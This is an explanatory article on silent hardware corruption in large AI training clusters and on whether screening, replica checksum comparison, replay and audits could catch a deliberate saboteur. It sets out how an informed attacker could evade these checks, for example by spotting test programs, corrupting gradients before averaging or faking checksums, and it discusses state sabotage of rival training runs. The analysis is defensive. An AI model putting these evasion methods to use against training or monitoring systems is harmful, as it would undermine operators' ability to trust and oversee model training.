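# Can checks for silent hardware corruption stop an attacker who knows them? Screening, replica comparison, replay and audits in AI training clusters

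## Silent hardware corruption and what changes when someone causes it on purpose

Silent data corruption (silent corruption for short) occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error signal. Training a large AI model spreads one calculation over thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a wrong number from any of them can end up in the finished model. Engineers try to catch these errors with periodic hardware tests, comparisons between copies of the model, checksums on the arithmetic, replays of suspicious calculations and monitoring of the model's error. They designed all of these checks for faulty chips. A person or a state could also corrupt a calculation deliberately, knowing which checks the operator uses, and there is much less evidence on how well the checks would work in that case.

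### How a training run works

A large language model is a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, and training is the search for good values. The arithmetic runs on accelerators, usually GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many multiplications at once). Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in training. ByteDance ran a single training job for three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025).

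In each training step, the machines run the model forward on a batch of text to get its predictions and compute the loss, a single number for how wrong the predictions were. They then work backward through the model to compute the gradient, a list with one entry per weight showing how that weight should change to reduce the loss. Finally, they update the weights using a rule called the optimizer, and the next step begins.

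Many copies of the model train side by side. Each copy, or replica, starts the step with the same weights and processes a different part of the batch, an arrangement called data parallelism. The replicas then pool their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, which averages them and gives every replica the same result. In its simplest form the update is

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

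where g₁ to g_N are the gradients from the N replicas and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Practical optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, so a wrong gradient goes on affecting the weights for some time after its own step.

If one replica in a run of 1,000 gets one entry of its gradient wrong by an amount e, that entry of the average is wrong by e/1,000. Every replica receives the same average, so all 1,000 copies move to the same slightly wrong weights and still match exactly at the next step.

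A model with hundreds of billions of weights does not fit on one chip, so each replica is spread across several. Tensor parallelism splits single layers across chips, pipeline parallelism puts successive groups of layers on different chips, and sharded parallelism divides up the optimizer's stored state. A chip may therefore hold data that has no second copy within its replica. A large run combines these methods, and its chips work in lockstep, so a single chip can halt the whole run by stopping or disturb it by miscomputing.

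To guard against crashes, the run saves checkpoints of its weights and optimizer state to storage at intervals. After a failure, the engineers replace the broken machine and restart from the latest checkpoint. A checkpoint saved after an unnoticed corruption contains the corruption too.

### What silent corruption is and how often it happens

In an early example from an ordinary processor, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced missing files in a Facebook database to a single core. When computing the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53, the core returned 0 instead of 156, though it computed 1.1 to the power 52 correctly. The software used the 0 as a file's size, treated the file as empty and never wrote it out. The machine's logs recorded no errors.

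Memory is partly protected by error-correcting codes, which store extra bits alongside the data to detect and repair most flipped bits. Arithmetic circuits have far less such protection. Some faults come from manufacturing defects and some from wear. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's production clusters and found that only a quarter of the faults had surfaced in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of service.

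Meta puts the present rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with an older rate of about one per million for random bit flips from causes such as radiation. Meta gives no time period, so its figure probably describes the share of chips that turn out to be defective at some point, which would be about sixteen in a cluster of 16,000. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports two well-known figures for whole training runs, both now some years old. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. According to the online reference page *silent data corruption*, Google did not explain exactly how it detected these events or whether it caught the smaller ones.

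The newest figure comes from AEGIS, which monitors training jobs at ByteDance while they run. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or roughly one every eight days on a job of 10,000 GPUs, which agrees quite well with Google's estimate. Llama 3's six interruptions work out at one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. A count of interruptions alone should give a lower rate, since only 3 of the 18 ByteDance incidents caused visible training failures, though different hardware could also explain part of the gap. The ByteDance count is a minimum, because at least one more faulty GPU corrupted a calculation that AEGIS did not cover, and Lei and colleagues do not rule out others.

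Visible corruption often appears as a "not a number" value, the result a chip gives for an undefined operation. This value spreads through every later calculation that uses it and can halt the whole cluster. A gradient that is wrong but plausible is worse for the operator, because training appears to progress and, according to Meta, the effects can take weeks or months to become noticeable. Ma and colleagues measured the size of accidental errors by training identical models on faulty and healthy machines in parallel. On the worst of 15 faulty machines, at its worst step, the error in the gradient was about 5% of the size of the gradient itself, and on most of the others it was below 2%. Over longer training, the loss on faulty machines stayed close to the loss on healthy ones while the weights drifted apart. Some of the faulty machines did produce sudden jumps in the loss when used to fine-tune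 an already trained model.

### What the checks take for granted

All the usual checks rely on the fault being unrelated to the check, an assumption so natural that few papers state it. Nothing makes a defective chip compute correctly while a test program runs and wrongly afterwards.

Scheduled testing can catch accidental faults even when each test is weak, because the tests are repeated. Meta runs one set of test programs over its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and a lighter set every few days. If each test independently has a probability p of exposing a defective chip, the probability of catching it within n tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, that is about 65% after ten tests. But an attacker who controls when the chip misbehaves can make p zero, and then no number of tests will catch it.

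Finding a faulty chip depends on its errors recurring. Every incident that Lei and colleagues found recurred on the same device, seconds to days later. Engineers could therefore fix the problem by removing the chip, and incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to 5 in the second. Zheng and colleagues locate defective GPUs by rerunning the affected workload until the error recurs. Some of their GPUs repeated the error on every replay, while others did so as rarely as once in a hundred million replays. An attacker who can move errors between machines and never repeat one in the same calculation removes the recurrence that both methods rely on.

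Comparisons between machines work because two chips rarely fail in the same way at the same time. An attacker who reaches something all the machines share can make them fail in the same way at once.

Many checks also accept small differences, because chips round their results and an alarm on every rounding error would be useless. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes one such set of checks, with an alarm threshold set on fault-free runs to give about one false alarm in 1,600 steps. When errors were injected into the training of a small Llama model with about a billion weights, the checks caught 43% of those that altered 10 numbers and 86% of those that altered 100,000. That is a reasonable tradeoff for accidental faults, since the checks mostly miss errors that alter the fewest numbers. But an attacker who knows the threshold can choose the most harmful of the errors that the checks miss.

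### Who the adaptive attacker is

An adaptive attacker knows the checks and chooses the time, place and size of the corruption accordingly. Such attackers differ widely in what they can access, what they know and what they want.

An attacker might have access to a single server, such as one that a technician services, to a component from a tampered batch, or to software that thousands of machines load. They might also have access to the checking programs or the place that stores their results. The type of access determines which checks are relevant. Comparing a machine with a healthy one is informative only while a healthy one remains. Checks for silent corruption also cover only one of several ways to tamper with a model. An attacker who can edit the training data doesn't need to cause wrong arithmetic, so the resulting model would pass even a perfect check on every multiplication.

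Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows the full design of a system and lacks only the key. The same assumption suits training clusters, because companies publish their checks in detail. Operators can still keep the test schedule, the alarm thresholds and the random seeds secret. A seed is the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, and anyone who has it can reproduce them. Recomputing a random 1% of the work won't catch an attacker who knows which 1% and tampers only with the rest. To replay a training run exactly, the operator must fix and record the seeds it used, and many people and programs need access to those seeds. The seed that selects what to check must therefore come from a separate source that they can't reach.

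An attacker may aim to crash the run. This is the mildest outcome for the defender, who notices at once and goes back to a checkpoint.

The attacker may instead want to cause delay. Silent faults can waste a lot of time even when they are accidental. Zheng and colleagues describe engineers who spent days or weeks hunting for bugs in correct code and considered the hardware only after ruling out everything else. They estimate that if a GPU's fault appears only 0.01% of the time, finding it with the older replay method takes as much computing as training about three complete models. A saboteur who wanted delay would try to imitate a fault that rare. Their own method cut diagnosis from days to under an hour, but only for faults that recur.

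The third possible aim is to make the model worse without delaying training or being noticed. The errors must be large enough to do lasting harm, but small or rare enough to pass every check for as long as the attack lasts. The main uncertainty about such attacks is how far apart these two limits are. They may be close together, because averaging over many replicas shrinks an error that comes from one machine, and training tolerates a good deal of noise.

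### Four meanings of "stop"

Whether a check can stop such a person depends on what one means by stopping.

In the strictest sense, stopping corruption means keeping the wrong result out of the weights, so the check must finish before the optimizer applies the update. Some checks do. In *TrainSDC*, an alarm triggers a recomputation before the update.

An alarm raised after corruption begins can still be in time. If the corruption begins at step s and the alarm comes at step a, the operator has to redo a − s steps, which is practical when the gap is short and a checkpoint from before s still exists. AEGIS relies on this, and its operators return to the previous checkpoint once it has confirmed an error. Slow corruption is harder to recover from because the gap is long and the engineers first have to work out what s was. If operators keep only recent checkpoints, all of them may be bad.

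The operator can also limit the damage without detecting anything. Gradient clipping, a common practice that caps the size of the gradients, incidentally does some of this by limiting how far any one step can move the weights. Other rules for combining gradients are designed to limit damage.

The last meaning is to identify the source, and here the difference between an accident and an attack is greatest. Removing the faulty chip is enough to fix an accident, but an attacker can use another chip. An alarm shows only that two computations disagree, so the operator has to investigate whether the cause is a defect, a bug or a saboteur. AEGIS once raised an alarm that looked exactly like a hardware fault, but Lei and colleagues traced it to a bug in the training software, which had written data outside its proper place in memory. An operator who has already seen a dozen defective GPUs will naturally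 assume that the next alarm comes from another one.

A check can do one of these four things well and be useless for the others. For example, clipping limits damage without identifying who caused it, while replay may identify the chip responsible only long after the harm is done.

### Why the question has come up

Much of the interest in deliberate corruption comes from an argument about states in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They expect great powers to threaten sabotage against any rival that seems close to building AI far beyond human ability, and they hope the threat can keep everyone from racing. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. One method they list is for hackers to "quietly degrade the training process" so that the finished model performs poorly, which they compare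 to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI development has no clear line that would justify an attack if crossed, that it is hard to tell who carried out an attack, and that sabotage might fail or escalate into war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that deterrence by sabotage works by disrupting a project beforehand, so it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who did it, and that fully automated AI research would be a usable line. Delaney, in a later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months.

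Covert degradation fits this deterrence scheme less well than a missile does. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, milder sabotage to serve as a warning. Degradation that nobody notices may still slow the victim down, but it can't serve that purpose. Delaney suggests that even without a successful attack, a state could claim to have planted something in a rival's training run, and the rival might then not trust its own model for military work. An operator who could show that the run was clean could counter such a claim. The strength of the checks therefore matters to the dispute whichever side is right about deterrence, but neither essay includes measurements of how well a real cluster's checks would work.

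Searches up to October 2026 found no published test of a frontier cluster's checks against an adaptive attacker. AI companies may well have run such tests, and they would have good reasons not to publish the results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes among its open questions how an AI project could secure itself against covert sabotage by states.

Published research on silent hardware corruption studies accidental faults, real or simulated. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports three million simulator-hours of injecting faults into a model of a GPU's circuits to learn what patterns of wrong numbers broken hardware produces. The developers of TrainSDC injected errors of fixed sizes. Ma, Zheng, Lei and their colleagues worked with defective machines from real clusters. A separate field, distributed learning with dishonest participants,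 tests defences against attackers who know them, but it uses models far smaller than those in frontier runs and focuses on how to combine gradients.

If a check misses a certain kind of accidental error, it will also miss an attacker who can produce that kind of error at will, so the 57% of ten-number errors that got past TrainSDC's checks on the Llama model are a weakness against attacks too. But catching accidental errors does not show that a check would catch an attacker. Lei and colleagues retested eight GPUs with known faults by running a training task ten times on each, and AEGIS flagged all eight. Those faults were accidental, whereas an attacker could behave correctly during all ten runs and corrupt a later one.

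## Periodic hardware tests and why passing them proves little

Fleet screening means running scheduled test programs on every machine in a data centre to find faulty chips. A test program gives the chip a calculation with a known answer and checks the result. If the result is wrong, engineers take the machine out of service. Screening needs no change to the training software, and a failed test points to a particular machine.

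### From the factory to the live machine

A chip goes through several rounds of testing before it does any useful work. The manufacturer tests every chip, but only briefly, because testing time limits how many chips the factory can ship. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, reports that manufacturers often regard more than several minutes per chip as impractical. The company that assembles the racks then tests them for a few days to a week. Finally, the data centre's operator does a burn-in, running test applications on the installed machines for anything from a few hours to a couple of days.

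Testing used to end there. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) explains why Meta kept testing. Chips change with age, so a correct result today doesn't guarantee correct results later. In one experiment, a device that ran the same calculations once a day failed after six months.

Meta's main testing tool, Fleetscanner, tests machines while they are out of service for other reasons, such as firmware upgrades or repairs. Once engineers have moved a machine's normal work elsewhere, the tests take about a minute on average. In 2022 Fleetscanner needed five to six months to reach nearly the whole fleet. By 2025 Meta gave the interval as 45 to 60 days. Meta had considered testing every machine on a fixed timer, for example every 15 days, but Dixit and colleagues noted in their 2021 paper that taking machines out of production just to test them has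 a high overhead.

A second tool, Ripple, runs short tests on machines while they serve applications, and it can cover the fleet in days. In 2022 it ran about 2.5 billion tests a month, averaging about 40 milliseconds each.

Dixit and colleagues compared the two tools on one family of CPU defects. Of the faults that at least one tool detected, Fleetscanner found 93% and Ripple found 77%. Both tools could find 70% of the faults, which took Ripple about 15 days and Fleetscanner about six months. Only Ripple found the 7% that Fleetscanner missed, because some faults appeared only when the chip switched often between test instructions and ordinary work. Nobody knows how many faults both tools missed, so 93% is an upper limit on Fleetscanner's true coverage.

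Meta's third tool, Hardware Sentinel, analyses the errors that ordinary applications raise in the operating system and looks for machines where they cluster on one processor core, so it needs no test program. Meta says that it outperforms the testing-based methods by 41% but does not explain how it measured the gain. Google similarly suspects a core when at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes occur there, provided there are five or more crashes of at least three kinds within 30 days. When Mitra and colleagues tested the suspected cores further, over 70% silently corrupted data.

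### How much the tests miss without an enemy

According to Google's records for one widely used type of server, a few days of testing between installation and first use caught 12% of the known defective machines, and later test programs caught another 29%. Crashes and other suspicious events exposed 49%, and checks built into important applications found the remaining 10%. Test programs therefore found about two-fifths of the defective machines that Google knew about.

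Some machines fail in use and then pass the tests. Bacon reports in *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* that normal screening and repair often failed to fix machines that had corrupted data in Spanner, Google's worldwide database. These machines went back into service and corrupted data again, and the Spanner team called them "recidivists". Google and its suppliers then developed screening programs for such machines, and Bacon says these programs catch "a significant number, but by no means all" of them.

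Tests do no better on GPUs. Zheng and colleagues, from ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, found that synthetic tests, which run artificial calculations instead of real training, missed over 60% of defective devices. Of the defective GPUs they evaluated, hardware diagnostic tools caught 30% and GPU-Burn, a stress test, caught 20%. A method that searches for the inputs most likely to provoke errors did best, at 37.5%. Hardware Sentinel caught only 17.5%, because abnormalities appeared in a GPU's logs too late.

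Passing a periodic test proves little mainly because a faulty GPU often gets most calculations right. Zheng and colleagues took four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates training, and tested each in six number formats. Two of the four gave errors in only one format. In a related experiment, a GPU gave wrong answers only when the input values fell within certain ranges. Dixit and colleagues give the simplified example of a chip that multiplies 3 by 5 correctly but returns 10 for 3 times 4. Voltage, clock speed and temperature can also affect whether a fault appears. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring code to the software on two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, so even close observation can hide a fault.

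Burn-in can also miss faults that appear with age. Most of the faults that Zheng and colleagues studied surfaced only after deployment: a quarter in the first two months of service, 10% within six months and the rest at around a year. Defective GPUs also vary widely in how often they err, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that a stress test of fixed length "is not a reliable acceptance criterion".

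The vendor's own diagnostics, which take hours, did about as badly. When Lei and colleagues ran them on the eight faulty machines that AEGIS had flagged in their retest, the diagnostics found two. An earlier paper from the same company, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, reported that such diagnostics found about 70% of faulty GPUs.

Lei and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to earlier screening. ByteDance stress-tests every GPU before production, and these eight had all passed, so the faults that such tests find easily were already gone. Eight machines are a small sample, but if the diagnostics caught 70% of faults like these, they would find two or fewer out of eight only about 1% of the time.

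This also weakens the case for repeating a weak test. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for the chance of catching a fault within n tests assumes the tests are independent. In practice, a chip that has passed a test once is more likely to pass it again, and repetition helps mostly with chips that are getting worse or that fail at random. Engineers can easily mistake the resulting drop in detections for success. Mitra and colleagues describe tests that seemed comprehensive because they found fewer and fewer faulty chips over time, until further testing found many more.

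Even a long test can miss a chip that rarely makes errors. Google inserted detailed checks into thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. The median defective accelerator produced about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking. A ten-hour test that provoked errors at the same rate would have about a 1% chance of catching that chip. A good test does better by concentrating on the calculations that go wrong, but engineers first have to know which ones those are.

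Passing a test is still some evidence that a chip has no accidental fault. If 16 of a cluster's 16,000 GPUs are defective, a test that catches 70% of faults leaves about 5 undetected, and one that catches 25% leaves 12.

### Why a deliberate fault can pass

When corruption is deliberate, the person causing it can take the test into account. The argument that screening gives little protection against that person depends on how a test differs from training.

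A test program is usually recognisable because it is separate from the training job and works through a set of inputs with known answers. Fleetscanner's tests need known inputs so that there is something to compare the results with. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, software in diesel cars recognised the conditions of an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on, so the cars passed for years while polluting heavily on the road.

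Some tests also happen at predictable times. Burn-in comes before the first training job, and Fleetscanner runs around maintenance, when the machine's normal work has moved elsewhere, so both would miss corruption that occurs only during long training jobs. Ripple is harder to avoid because it tests at all hours, alongside real work. But its tests are still specific sequences of instructions, and its published detection figures come from CPUs with accidental defects, so they give little idea of how well it would detect sabotage on GPUs.

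Finally, a chip that errs only under conditions the test doesn't create will pass. This happens with accidental faults, and research on hardware Trojans shows that someone can also arrange it on purpose. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, made during design or manufacture. It has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the harm it then does. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) explains that the trigger is typically a rare condition, so that the chip passes normal functional tests.

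Their own experiments used small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They assumed that a chip maker's customer had already trained the network, and that the attacker could alter the circuits but had never seen the test data. Changing an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer made the network misread a chosen input as the digit the attacker wanted, and its answers on the test data did not reveal the tampering.

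Sabotaging a training run this way would be harder. Clements and Lao used a small network that was already trained. The numbers inside a GPU keep changing during training, so a Trojan there would need a different kind of trigger, which they did not study. The attacker would also need access to the design or manufacture of a commercial GPU, which few attackers have. But the weakness they exploited applies to functional tests in general, because no test can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A circuit can be right on every input tested and wrong on others.

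An attacker who tampers with software can evade hardware tests more easily. If only the training job loads the altered code, healthy chips will pass any hardware test because the test never runs that code.

Methods such as Hardware Sentinel run no test program that an attacker could recognise. They rely on corrupted calculations causing errors that the operating system can record. Accidental faults often cause such errors, judging by Google's 49% figure, but a saboteur who wants to degrade a model quietly has good reason to avoid crashes.

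Bacon's paper includes a simple model that helps to show how much this matters. Suppose a bad chip makes errors at rate R. A fraction E of them do harm that nobody notices, a fraction D raise an alarm, and engineers remove the chip after K alarms. Alarms then arrive at rate R × D, so the chip stays in service for a time K / (R × D). The number of harmful errors in that time is

R × E × K / (R × D) = K × E / D

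Bacon's full version also accounts for the share of time the database and the alerting programs are running. The error rate R cancels out because a chip that errs more often does more harm per day, but engineers remove it sooner. Bacon calls this "somewhat counterintuitive".

When corruption is accidental, the ratio of E to D depends on the defect and on how good the checks are. An attacker tries to make it as large as possible. If K is 2 and harmful errors are as common as alarms, the chip makes about two harmful errors before it is removed. With one alarm per thousand harmful errors, it makes about 2,000. If D is zero, the chip stays in use until the operator retires it. Passing a test is then almost no evidence against sabotage, because both clean machines and competently tampered ones pass.

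### Secret timing, real workloads and access logs

Defenders can make this harder by choosing test times at random, keeping them secret, and running tests without first clearing other jobs off the machine. An attacker then can't rely on the schedule and has to recognise the test itself.

Tests drawn from real training work are also harder for an attacker to recognize, and they catch more accidental faults. Engineers found ten of the 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied by running production workloads as offline stress tests and checking the numbers. Their diagnosis system, SDCHunter, replays the real workload for the same reason. If an attacker can't tell such a test from training, the corruption has to occur in both or in neither. Suppose it occurs at random in one training step out of 10,000. A test of 100 steps would have about a 1% chance of including a corrupted step, and weekly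 tests for a year would have about a 40% chance. That is a real risk for an attacker, particularly one who has tampered with many machines.

Making a test look exactly like training is difficult because a large job uses thousands of GPUs, and no operator wants to stop all of them for a test. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same job on fewer GPUs, the training software chose different ways of dividing and combining the work. A smaller test is therefore not quite the same calculation as training, and the difference may be visible from inside the machine. An attacker who corrupts very few steps is also hard to catch with tests, although such an attacker may not be able to do much harm.

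Logs of who worked on a machine raise an attacker's risk of being caught afterwards. People and new code reach a machine during repairs, firmware upgrades and software installation. An operator who records who did this work, and with which parts, can compare those records with later failures. This would deter a technician more than someone who tampered with a component before delivery.

Current practice discards much of the evidence that such an investigation could use. Mitra and colleagues report that Google replaces most suspect chips without a full diagnosis, because diagnosis costs too much, and sends fewer than 10% to the vendor for detailed analysis. Vendors could not reproduce the problem in 36% of those, and another 7% were damaged in transit. A saboteur whose chip failed a test would probably lose the chip and face no investigation. Keeping failed chips and examining a random sample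 for tampering would change that, at some expense.

The testing system needs protection too, because an attacker who controlled the test software could report passes for tampered machines or use it to get into every machine in the fleet. Ripple's tests run across Meta's entire fleet. Meta's engineers built in safeguards so that a defective test could not disrupt the whole fleet, but those safeguards deal with mistakes rather than attacks. Some newer chips also let the operator run stored test patterns through their internal circuits while the chips are in service. Mitra and colleagues mention potential security vulnerabilities in this kind of testing but don't analyse them.

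### What removing natural faults is worth

Screening may help security most by reducing the accidental faults that give a saboteur cover. Bacon describes the same effect with software bugs. After engineers have spent hours or days tracing an error to faulty hardware, they are less willing to investigate the next one. Bugs have reached production in Spanner because engineers mistook a very rare failure for silent corruption. They could plausibly make the same mistake about an attack.

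Removing faulty chips leaves an attacker fewer accidental faults to hide among. Incidents at ByteDance became rarer as engineers removed the GPUs that AEGIS had flagged. If the two halves of the AEGIS deployment involved similar amounts of computing, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have gone from one incident every five or six days to about one every two weeks. AEGIS found those GPUs during training, but removing them has the same benefit whichever check finds them. With fewer accidents, engineers have time to investigate each one properly.

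Screening also catches crude tampering, such as a modified part that errs all the time. To get past it, an attacker must know something about the tests and control when the errors occur, which rules out some people who could otherwise do damage.

Other checks also need healthy machines to compare against. SDCHunter assumes that at least one of the groups of machines it compares is healthy. If every group were corrupted in the same way, Zheng and colleagues would fall back on machines known to be good and on vendor diagnostics. Screening makes an accidental fault less likely to spoil such a comparison. But if a machine counts as good because it passed the tests, screening does not stop an attacker from getting a tampered machine accepted.

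## Comparing replicas: which errors show up and which are averaged into every copy

Screening tests a chip on sample calculations, while comparing replicas tests the training run itself. In plain data parallelism, the replicas should hold exactly the same weights after every step, because they start with the same weights and apply the same averaged gradient. If one replica's weights differ, either a machine made an error or the software has a bug.

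Each replica computes a checksum of its own weights, and the machines exchange only these short numbers, because sending hundreds of billions of weights over the network would be slow. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes how the AI company Adept added this check after a faulty machine disturbed its training runs. Adept's checksums cover the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. The method is still in use. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models trained on 6,144 and 2,048 GPUs, calls such comparisons important for preventing both silent and visible failures in large runs.

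### Errors before and after the average

Suppose four replicas compute gradients of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 for the same weight. The gradients differ because each replica processed different text, and their mean is 1.0. If the old weight is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.1, every replica sets the weight to 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.90.

If a faulty chip in the third replica turns its 0.8 into 1.6, the mean becomes (1.0 + 1.2 + 1.6 + 1.0) / 4 = 1.2. The all-reduce gives this mean to every replica, so each one sets the weight to the same wrong value, 1.88, and all four checksums match.

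If instead the gradients and the mean are correct but the third replica makes an error when applying the mean, it may end up with a weight of 1.88 while the others have 1.90. The wrong weight is the same as before, but only one replica has it, so that replica's checksum differs from the rest.

Comparing replicas catches errors made after the all-reduce but misses errors made before it, when nearly all the arithmetic is done. The forward and backward passes take up most of a training step, while Poolside reports that the optimizer took less than 1% of the step time on its larger model. If a chip training that model made errors at random moments, the comparison could catch fewer than one in a hundred of them.

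Elsen and colleagues are still hopeful, because they expect that hardware which makes undetectable errors will probably make a detectable one too. The operator can then go back to a checkpoint old enough to be clean. Bacon's ratio of harmful errors to alarms gives a rough idea of how many errors get through before an alarm. If 1% of a chip's errors raise an alarm, and engineers remove the chip after the first alarm, about a hundred errors will have entered the average by then. Averaging makes many of them harmless. But some defective chips may never raise an alarm, because a fault can affect a single kind of operation, which the update may hardly use.

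An attacker who controls what one machine computes can choose to corrupt only its gradients and leave the update alone, and comparing replicas will then never raise an alarm.

Comparing replicas still restricts an attacker who knows about the check. Without it, they could alter one replica's weights directly and make every later gradient from that replica wrong. The comparison forces them to work through the average instead, where each replica's gradient counts for only 1/N. With four replicas, moving the mean by 0.2 takes an error of 0.8 in one of them. With 1,000 replicas, it takes an error of 200, which would stand out. A plain average doesn't limit the size of such an error, but gradient clipping and other rules for combining gradients do.

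### How long a mismatch lasts

Elsen and colleagues say only that their comparison runs every N steps, and Poolside says only that its comparison runs "periodically". For accidental faults, the interval hardly affects whether the comparison finds the error. Once the third replica has 1.88 where the others have 1.90, all four apply the same later updates, so the gap stays roughly the same and a comparison a hundred steps later will still find it.

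The interval does affect how much damage the error does before it is caught. During those hundred steps, the third replica computed its gradients from a wrong weight, and the all-reduce mixed them into the average for all four replicas, so the other three are now slightly wrong too. Copying their weights onto the third replica would make the checksums agree again without undoing the damage, so the operator has to return to a checkpoint from before the error.

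An attacker might also put the correct weights back before the next comparison. The checksums would then match even though the wrong gradients had already reached every copy. Comparing after every step, or at times the attacker can't predict, would make this much harder. This would add very little network traffic, but each chip would have to read all the weights it holds.

Another weakness is that each machine computes and reports its own checksum. Hardware faults aren't designed to hide errors, but an attacker who controls a machine's software can make it report the checksum that the others expect. Having a different machine read the weights and compute the checksum would be safer.

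### Errors inside the all-reduce

After adding the check, Elsen and colleagues expected any mismatch to involve one machine that differed from all the others. They saw some cases like that, but in one case about a third of the machines had one checksum and the rest had another. The chance of so many machines independently making the same error is practically zero.

In a common version of all-reduce, the machines form a ring. They first add up the gradients by passing a running total around the ring, a phase called reduce-scatter. With the four gradients above, the total goes from 1.0 to 2.2, then 3.0, then 4.0. In the second phase, called all-gather, they pass the finished total around the ring until each machine has a copy. In practice, they split the gradient into chunks so that every machine does some of the adding at the same time.

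If a machine adds wrongly in the first phase, every machine gets the same wrong total, so the checksums agree. If a number changes in transit during the second phase, every machine further along the ring copies the wrong value. This splits the machines into two groups, which matches the pattern Elsen and colleagues saw.

The comparison therefore catches errors in the second phase and misses errors in the first. Trusting the majority is still risky, because if the number changes on the first hop of the second phase, only one machine has the right total.

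Accidental errors of this kind may be rare now. Lei and colleagues found no silent corruption caused by communication between chips in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. They suggest this is because the network links have several layers of error checking. Those layers protect numbers in transit but would not stop software that deliberately sends a wrong number.

### What the comparison has found in practice

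Poolside says the comparison mainly catches silent corruption from defective GPUs. Its example is one machine whose errors pushed the overall size of the gradient up to about a million. The machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, which Poolside attributes to smaller numbers inside the model at the time. An abnormal gradient suggests that the errors entered before or during the all-reduce, so it isn't clear that the checksum comparison found the machine.

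The evidence that the comparison finds software bugs is stronger. In one case, Poolside's checkpoint software had converted some optimizer settings to a more precise number format on only one replica, so the replicas' weights slowly drifted apart. In another, healthy GPUs computed different updates. Poolside's optimizer, Muon, puts the accumulated gradients for each block of weights through a series of matrix multiplications before updating the block, and parts of this calculation gave slightly different results from one run to the next. Chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can affect the rounding. Poolside fixed this by requiring versions of these operations that always give the same result.

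Fixing such bugs, like removing faulty chips, also leaves an attacker fewer innocent mismatches to hide among.

### Which parts of the model have a second copy

Comparing replicas requires two chips to have computed the same thing independently. The number of chips that do so depends on how the operator has divided the model.

Under tensor and pipeline parallelism, each chip's part of the model has copies only in the other replicas. If there is more than one replica, an operator can compare each chip with the chips in the same position in the others. The rule about errors before and after the all-reduce still applies.

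Sharded parallelism saves memory by removing duplicate copies of data across replicas. Microsoft researchers developed one widely used version, ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), in three stages, each splitting more of the stored data among the workers. A worker here is the group of chips that processes one share of the batch, which in plain data parallelism is the same as a replica.

Stage 1 divides the optimizer state among the workers. NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo training software describes a similar arrangement, in which each data-parallel process holds and separately saves its own part of the optimizer state. Every worker still has all the weights, so their checksums can still be compared. But only one worker computes the update for each part of the weights and sends the result to the others. If that worker makes an error, they all receive the same wrong weights and the checksums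 agree. The comparison now catches only errors made while sending the weights or storing them afterwards.

Stage 2 also divides up the averaged gradient. Stage 3 divides up the weights themselves, and workers temporarily fetch the parts they need for each layer as they reach it. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, calls its equivalent Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP). Elsen and colleagues note that their check is impossible with full sharding because the state no longer has a duplicate.

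Mixture-of-experts layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. Poolside's smaller model uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token. Poolside spreads the experts over eight GPUs, so within a replica each expert's weights are on one GPU.

The table shows where second copies exist. Activations are the intermediate results that a model computes on its way to a prediction.

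| Way of dividing the work | Weights | Optimizer state | Gradients | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | One copy per replica | One copy per replica | None before averaging, then one copy per replica | None |
| Tensor parallelism | Copies only in other replicas | Copies only in other replicas | None before averaging, then copies in other replicas | None, except results that the chips gather and share |
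| Pipeline parallelism | Copies only in other replicas | Copies only in other replicas | None before averaging, then copies in other replicas | None, except that neighbouring stages both briefly hold what one sends the other |
| ZeRO stage 1 | One copy per worker, but one worker computes each part | None | None before averaging, then one copy per worker | None |
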